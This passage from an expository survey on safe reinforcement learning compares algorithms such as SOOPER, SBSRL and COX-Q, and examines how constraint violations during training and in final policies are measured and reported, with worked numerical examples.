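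Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks. Each agent started with a policy trained under slightly wrong physics and continued learning under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five. On each task, its final reward was the best or close to it among the methods that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit on a balancing task where its only input was small grayscale images.

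They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tires. The cautious policy came from a simple simulator. Over five training runs the car stayed within its cost limit, and by the end it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

### Passing the test in every sampled model

SBSRL, a method by Vignola and colleagues, checks the policy before the episode begins. It randomly samples several models of the robot's dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the method restricts each model to the range that the data allow. The models' predictions then differ less, and policies that once failed in one of them begin to pass.

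The guarantee depends on having at least one sampled model that is close to the true one. If some model matches the true dynamics to within $\zeta$ (here a distance between models), a policy that is safe in that model is also safe in reality, provided that the limit is tightened by

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{m}\,T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ the size of the random noise in the dynamics. With 4 variables, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is 200,000 times $\zeta$. To keep it down to 1, some sampled model must be accurate to within 0.000005.

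Random draws rarely come that close. Even if a draw had one chance in ten of matching any single variable, it would match all four only once in 10,000 draws, and the method would need about 30,000 models to be 95% sure of a match. With eight variables, it would need about 300 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large but report that far fewer were enough in practice.

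SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. The policy must be expected to encounter at least a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the agent runs it. If no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and training stops. The final policy is then nearly the best among those that the agent could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies. SBSRL has no safe way to find a better policy that may exist but can be reached only through unsafe ones.

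SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode over five runs on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also trained a neural-network version on a race car like the one above, over three runs, with the energy lost in collisions as the cost. This version stayed safe and improved on its starting policy, while one that used the average of its cost predictions lost more energy in collisions during training. Latyshev and colleagues had preferred averaging, but they were weighing reward along with safety.

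### What "safe in every episode" covers

OptPess-LP, SOOPER and SBSRL all guarantee that every training policy is feasible, but only in expected cost, so single episodes can still go far over the limit. SOOPER is somewhat stricter because it tracks the cost already incurred in the current episode and acts more cautiously when that cost is unexpectedly high. The other two choose a policy in advance and do not adjust for cost already incurred.

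The guarantee also holds only with probability $1-\delta$ for OptPess-LP and SOOPER, and $1-2\delta$ for SBSRL. This probability covers the whole run, so with $\delta = 0.05$, up to one OptPess-LP run in twenty may include infeasible policies. In those runs, the theorem does not bound how many policies are infeasible or how far they exceed the limit.

Finally, the assumptions have to be true. SOOPER and SBSRL require the designer to supply a bound on how irregular the robot's dynamics can be. If that bound is too low, the agent becomes overconfident and may break the limit while passing all its own checks. The experiments cannot show whether this happens often. On the real cars, both methods used groups of neural networks instead of the models in the theorems. Also, a method that broke the limit in 45% of its training runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing five runs in a row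 without breaking it.

### Where the safe policy comes from

Kalagarla and colleagues call the assumption that a safe policy is known strong and unsatisfactory. Arguably, it also leaves out the hard part of the problem, which is finding a safe controller.

Many systems already have a safe policy before training begins. A factory robot or a power plant usually runs under a cautious controller long before anyone considers reinforcement learning, and that controller's weakness is its performance. Confirming that it is safe may not take much data. Suppose its recorded cost averages 0.15 per episode on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.25. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 150 independent episodes, which the system would have run anyway, are enough to be 95% confident that the controller's expected cost is within the limit.

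OptPess-PrimalDual and the method of Kalagarla and colleagues drop the assumption, but as a result both lose the guarantee for single episodes. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration without prior knowledge is generally an ill-posed problem, because nothing could certify any policy as safe.

The objection is stronger for a new machine with no operating history. Its cautious policy has to come either from a simulator, in which case someone must know how far the simulator can differ from reality, or from recorded data, which someone must first collect. For one experiment, Wendl and colleagues used 2 million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task (2,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each). Vignola and colleagues prepared their race car with recordings of real driving. For a method like theirs, training violation is measured only after the recordings end, so it excludes any collisions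 that happened during recording.

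## Measuring both quantities in experiments

Violation during training and feasibility of the final policy both depend on expected costs under the true model, which experimenters usually do not know. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) calls the two corresponding goals safe exploration and safe convergence, and notes that people commonly conflate them. An experiment has to measure each separately to address both.

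### What an experiment can compute

In a small environment whose transition probabilities and costs the experimenter knows, a policy's expected cost can be calculated exactly. Let $V_h(s)$ be the expected cost from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$. It is zero once the episode is over, and for earlier steps

$$V_h(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl(c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Bigr).$$

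Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P$ gives the true transition probabilities. We can compute $J_c(\pi, M^*)$ by working backward from the last step to the first. Repeating this for every policy in a training run gives the exact signed sum and positive-part sum. Theorists can do this in tiny simulations, such as the five-state problem of Müller and colleagues, but the learning agent is not given the results.

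For a robot, the experimenter has to run the policy many times and average the costs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of episodes. If episode costs lie between 0 and 100, the average of $n$ independent test episodes falls short of the true expected cost by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2/100^2}$. Setting $t = 3$ and allowing a 5% chance of error gives

$$n \ge \frac{100^2 \ln 20}{2 \times 3^2} \approx 1{,}665.$$

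With a limit of 25, an average of 22 or less over 1,665 test episodes is therefore good evidence that the policy is feasible. The calculation is one-sided because only an underestimate can lead someone to accept an infeasible policy. Guarding against overestimates as well would take 2,050 episodes.

The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range of possible costs. In the hazard-avoidance task of Ray and colleagues, an episode can cost up to 1,000, so the same precision takes about 166,000 episodes, nearly 17 times as many as the simpler robots had for training. Hoeffding's inequality holds even for the most spread-out costs possible, but real costs usually vary less. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the average roughly follows a bell curve, about $(1.645\,\sigma/t)^2$ episodes are enough, which is 188 for the coin-flipping robot, with its costs of 0 or 50.

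This shortcut fails when high-cost episodes are rare. Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 500 and 24 in the rest. Its expected cost is about 26, which is over the limit. A test of 188 episodes has a 69% chance of missing every high-cost episode, and the experimenter would then measure a cost of 24 every time and see no spread.

Constrained training tends to produce a policy whose expected cost is exactly at the limit, and neither formula helps with such a policy. No finite number of episodes can show that it is feasible, so a designer who wants evidence of safety has to train for a cost somewhat below the limit.

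Training violation is harder to estimate because each policy runs for only a few episodes before the next update. The total realized cost still gives a good estimate of the signed sum.

Sampling noise, however, inflates the positive-part sum. Suppose that 333 policies each run for 30 episodes, each policy has an expected cost of exactly 25, and single episodes have a standard deviation of 25. The true positive-part sum is zero. But the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of 4.6, so about half of the policies will look unsafe, and the apparent excess averages 1.8 per episode. Over the whole run, that adds up to about 18,000 units of violation that never happened, and longer training increases the error.

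In a simulator, one could freeze each policy and test it on 1,665 extra episodes. This would take more than 50 times as many episodes as training and would still leave a false total of about 2,400. Understandably, most experiments report something simpler.

### The Safety Gym protocol

Before 2019, some researchers compared algorithms by looking at curves of expected cost and preferring those with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state during training. Ray and colleagues proposed a common procedure along with their benchmark, Safety Gym, which has 18 constrained environments: three robots, each with three tasks at two levels of difficulty. For every training run, they recommend reporting the final policy's reward, whether the final policy satisfies the constraint, and the *cost rate*,

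$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{total number of steps in the environment}}.$$

They wanted the last of these to include everything the agent actually did, not just its behavior in separate tests.

They called this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and gave several arguments for it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Runs of different lengths can be compared, at least roughly, though a much longer run can average away a bad start. Equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, so they saw no reason to count only the cost above the limit. The cost rate is also easy to check against the constraint. With 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25, the average training episode was within the limit if the cost rate is at most 25/1,000 = 0.025.

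That check is the signed sum in another form. If all episodes have $H$ steps, then $\rho_c H$ is the average realized cost per episode, and

$$\rho_c H - d \approx \frac{\text{signed sum}}{K}.$$

A cost rate of 0.025 or less is therefore evidence that the mixture policy is feasible. Like the signed sum, however, the cost rate can be the same for a run whose cost swings widely and a steady run, although the steady run is clearly preferable. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

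The cost rate also includes costs that the constraint permits, so it does not measure how far episodes exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode. A robot that incurs a cost of 24 in every episode never exceeds it and has a cost rate of 0.024. Another robot incurs a cost of 5 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. It averages 14.5 per episode, for a cost rate of 0.0145, but its bad episodes are 75 over the limit. The second robot is safer if every unit of cost does the same harm, but if the limit marks the point where equipment starts to break, the first robot is safer and the cost rate ranks them in the wrong order.

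### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on all 18 environments, training each algorithm three times in each environment. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are standard methods that ignore cost. Their Lagrangian versions add an adjustable penalty on cost, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits the predicted cost of each update. Training lasted 10 million steps for the two simpler robots and 100 million for the four-legged one.

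| Algorithm | Final violation | Cost rate | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.240 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

All figures are relative to PPO. The final violation is the final policy's excess over 25 divided by PPO's excess, or zero if the final policy does not exceed 25. The reported cost rate is the algorithm's cost rate divided by PPO's.

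For PPO-Lagrangian, the final violation is 0.026 and the cost rate is 0.245. The gap between these numbers does not show that the algorithm was far more dangerous during training than at the end, because the two columns have different zero points. Suppose PPO's cost in some environment is 100 per episode, both at the end and on average over training. A learner whose cost stayed exactly at the limit of 25 throughout training would never break the constraint, but it would have a final violation of 0 and a relative cost rate of 0.25.

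On the same assumption, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost would be 25 + 0.026 × 75 ≈ 27, and its average over training would be 24.5. CPO's would be about 69 and 65. Most of the gap between the columns would disappear. These conversions are only illustrative because the published averages combine 18 environments in which PPO's cost differed. Checking whether an algorithm's average cost during training was within the limit requires the unadjusted cost rate, which Ray and colleagues plotted for each environment beside a line at 0.025.

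Which Lagrangian method looks safer also depends on the measurement. The TRPO version had the smaller violation at the end but the higher cost rate over training. With only three runs per environment, these small differences may be due to chance. The contrast is starker for the four-legged robot, where CPO had a lower cost rate over training (0.878) than PPO, which ignores cost, but a slightly larger final violation (1.065).

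On that robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a final violation of only 0.021 but a return of 0.0, so it kept its costs down without learning the task. Safety figures mean little without the reward, so Ray and colleagues first placed every agent that broke the constraint below every agent that satisfied it, then ranked algorithms on reward and cost rate together.

The table is now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and cautioned that each may not have performed as well as it could. They also left out the failure predictor that had given CPO a safety margin in most of its original tasks. They attributed CPO's poor performance to approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than the earlier ones.

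### Severity behind equal totals

Ten unsafe steps add the same amount to the total cost whether a robot clips the edge of a hazard ten times or drives into the middle and stays there. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the long stay is usually more harmful. They also think the agent learns less from it, because brief contacts show where the safe region ends. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row.

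Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), measures the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe behavior:

1. For each training episode, find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values among the episodes that the agent collected before one update.
3. Average the results over many updates.

Eckel and colleagues calculate the metric separately for each third of training, so that safe behavior later in training doesn't obscure unsafe behavior at the start. They also keep only the worst 10% of the values from step 2. A result of 0.5 then means that in these worst batches the agent was in danger for about half an episode without a break.

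They tested five algorithms on a simple task in which a point earns more the closer it gets to the center of a circle, but most of the circle is forbidden. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and an off-policy method called WCSAC, which constrains the average cost of the worst episodes, had the same cost rate:

| | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.11 | 0.11 |
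| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Final cost (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

CPO's longest violations became much shorter as training went on, while WCSAC continued to spend long stretches in the forbidden region. By this metric, CPO explored more safely. But CPO's final policy was well over the limit, while WCSAC's had almost no cost. The cost rate alone shows no difference between the two algorithms.

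The comparison is biased against CPO. CPO collected ten episodes before each update, so step 2 picked the worst of ten, while WCSAC collected only one. After the final filter, CPO's score reflects roughly the worst 1% of its episodes and WCSAC's the worst 10%. CPO still scored better, which strengthens the result, but in closer comparisons the difference in batch size could determine which algorithm ranks higher.

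A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On an easier level, TRPO-Lagrangian scored only 0.22 in the last two thirds of training because it took the shortest path through the forbidden region. Its final cost was 9.39, nearly twice the limit, and its cost rate was the highest of the five algorithms. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading the metric together with the cost curve. The metric also doesn't suit every kind of harm, since ten separate one-step collisions with pedestrians would get a better score than one ten-step skid across an empty patch of ice.

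### Two experiments from 2026

Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard model-free agents without stored experience have to keep having accidents to learn about them. Off-policy agents can reuse old data, so they need fewer new episodes. But they often collect data with a more exploratory policy than the one they are learning, so an experimenter has to track constraint violations under both policies.

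*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) plots these costs separately. Its algorithm, COX-Q, shifts the agent's actions toward ones that might earn more reward. When the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q adjusts the direction of the shift so that it neither raises the predicted cost nor lowers the predicted reward. It also shrinks the shift if the predicted cost would otherwise cross the limit or if costs in recent data were too high. To avoid underestimating costs, it trains five networks to predict the whole range of possible future costs and can discard their lowest predictions.

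In ten training runs on each of four simulated robots with a speed limit, COX-Q kept its constraint cost near or below the allowed level during data collection, while its test cost soon fell almost to zero. Someone who saw only the test curve would conclude that the agent had hardly ever broken the speed limit during training. Several competing methods exceeded the allowed cost during data collection on at least one robot.

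On five navigation tasks, both costs exceeded the limit of 10 early in training because the networks underestimated rare costs, but both ended below it. The new exploration rule made little difference there, and the quality of the cost estimates mattered more. Reward and cost pulled the shift in opposite directions in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so the rule seldom had a conflict to resolve.

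The third set of tests used three simulated traffic scenarios, in which a car had to overtake, cross an intersection or turn at a T-junction. Li and colleagues trained each method once per scenario for 512,000 steps and then ran 2,000 test episodes. The table gives totals across the three scenarios, and its training column includes both collisions and driving off the road.

| Method | Collisions in 6,000 test episodes | Tests that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
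|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
| SACLag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| TQC-ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

TQC-ORAC explores optimistically and doesn't limit constraint violations while collecting data. It had far fewer test collisions than CAL, a more cautious off-policy method, but in every scenario it had more than twice as many unsafe events during training. The lower number of test collisions is partly due to episodes in which it ran out of time before finishing, which happened in 887 of 2,000 episodes in the overtaking scenario.

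COX-Q had the fewest test collisions overall, and CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training. Which is safer depends on how long the trained car will be used. COX-Q had 624 more unsafe events than CAL in training, but 115 fewer collisions and off-road accidents in the tests, or about one fewer in every 52 trips. At that rate, a car trained with COX-Q would need about 33,000 trips to make up for the extra unsafe events in training. This estimate is weak because Li and colleagues did only one training run per scenario, but it can be made only because they reported both training and test results.

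None of these final policies was feasible. Each unsafe event counted as 10 and the limit was an average of 0.01 per episode, so a feasible policy could have at most one event in a thousand episodes. COX-Q's best result was 14 events in 2,000 episodes, seven times the limit. Li and colleagues chose a limit close to zero on purpose, so that the car would always count as over the limit and the exploration rule would have conflicts to resolve. The experiment therefore compares how much harm the methods cause and does not test whether any of them satisfies a realistic constraint.

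Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, set out to reduce the total cost of training and also the number of rare episodes with very high costs. SHAPO modifies the update step of existing algorithms:

1. Find the small change to the current policy that would do the most damage, according to the latest data.
2. Work out which way the parameters should move to improve that damaged policy.
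3. Move the original policy's parameters in that direction.

This gives rare bad outcomes more weight. Mani and colleagues derive a formula for a simple policy that picks actions from a bell curve. With the perturbation size they use as an illustration, an unsafe action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30% more influence on the update than usual, and an equally rare good action has about 24% less. With the much smaller size that worked best in most of their experiments, both changes are only about 4%.

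Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods, including CPO, and ran each version five times. On two Safety Gym tasks, they measured the cost rate over 10 million steps. For two simulated walking robots, they counted every fall during 5 million steps. SHAPO improved the safety or the reward of the methods it modified, and often both. The comparison may slightly favor SHAPO, because they tuned its settings for these tasks but used published settings for the original methods.

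The SHAPO paper also reports high percentiles of episode cost. For the four-legged robot, SHAPO consistently lowered the 95th percentile, while the unmodified methods did not. For the two-legged robot, the 95th percentile stayed near 1, so the paper reports the 80th instead. Because a fall ends the episode, each episode contains at most one, and a high percentile shows that falls are common, not how severe they are. If the 95th percentile is 1, the robot falls in at least 5% of episodes. The paper's main charts plot return against total training cost, and separate cost curves show whether the final policy is feasible.

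### Choices that change the verdict

Two researchers can train the same agent and reach opposite conclusions about its safety because they report it differently. For example, they may differ on whether to leave the policy's randomness on during testing. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) switched it off in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so the agent always took its preferred action. On a task where the agent moves in a circle, their algorithm's reward was 96 in the tests but about 47 during training.

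Removing randomness can lower or raise the measured cost. The robot on the narrow path slipped into the hazard only because of its exploration noise, so without that noise its cost is zero. Another robot might take the shortcut in 50% of episodes and the detour in the rest, for an average cost of 25. If training raises the probability of the shortcut to 50.1%, the version without randomness always takes the shortcut, for a cost of 50. The test should use whichever version people will deploy.

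Researchers also have to decide whether the last policy or a selected one counts as final. Retesting a selected policy corrects for luck in the selection, but readers still need to know how many saved policies failed, because an algorithm that produced one good policy out of 300 is less reliable than one that produced 299.

An average over training runs can meet the cost limit even when some of the runs exceed it. On one level of the circle task, Eckel and colleagues report a final cost of 3.49 for WCSAC, under the limit of 5. They explain that some runs ignored the forbidden region while others had a cost of zero. The costs of the three runs add up to about 10.5, so if at least one was zero, at least one other must have been over 5. Ray and colleagues avoided this problem in their violation column by calculating each run's excess over the limit before averaging, so that a safe run can't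 cancel out an unsafe one.

Estimating how often training produces an unsafe agent requires repeating the training, not just the tests. Sun and colleagues used five training runs for their learning curves, but their main table comes from a single training run of each algorithm, tested with ten random seeds. The table therefore shows only how much the results vary between tests.

The same table shows why an average needs a measure of spread. On the circle task, CPO had a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 59. Costs cannot be negative, so at least one result must have been above 200, more than eight times the limit of 25. On another task, CPPOPID had a mean cost of 24.62 and a standard deviation of 37. Under the rule that Sun and colleagues used, it was the best algorithm there, because every algorithm with a higher reward had a mean cost over 25. Its mean was only 0.38 below the limit.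 If the standard deviation describes single episodes, it would take about 25,000 test episodes to confirm that the true mean is below 25.

Many papers report an average over the last few batches of training, as Ray and colleagues did for PPO's reference values. This reduces noise, but it measures a mixture of recent policies. Learner B, which alternates between costs of 18 and 2, averages exactly 10 over any even number of late episodes, so it appears to meet its limit. Learner C's last policy has a cost of 12, but the average over its last ten episodes is 5.7. A late window also excludes early training, when all of Learner A's violations occurred.

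Similarly, Li and colleagues left the first 5,120 steps of training out of their accident counts for the driving tests. Those steps are only 1% of training, and omitting them doesn't necessarily change the ranking, but they are also when the car had learned the least about driving.

Removing outliers is even riskier because it can hide the worst violations. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, recommends looking at the costs of all training episodes, including the worst violation and how often costs stay below the limit. Its plots show these costs for five runs on each of four tasks, but they leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose 990 episodes cost 5 and ten cost 200. The mean is about 7 and the standard deviation about 19, so the filter removes all ten bad episodes and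 the worst remaining cost is 5.

### What a paper should report

Most of these problems disappear if researchers publish a few numbers for every training run, before any averaging. For training, they are:

- the cost limit, the number of episodes and the number of steps, counted from the agent's first action in the environment
- the total cost, from which a reader can work out the cost rate and estimate the signed sum
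- an estimate of the positive-part sum, with the number of episodes used to estimate each policy's cost
- the share of episodes over the limit and the cost of the worst one, with no outliers removed

For the final policy, they are:

- the rule that selected it, and whether its randomness was on or off in testing
- its average reward and cost over fresh test episodes, with the number of episodes, an upper confidence bound on the expected cost and the worst episode

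The paper should also report how many runs ended with a policy that exceeded the limit. If the agent trained in a simulator, the test episodes have to come from the environment where people will use the agent.
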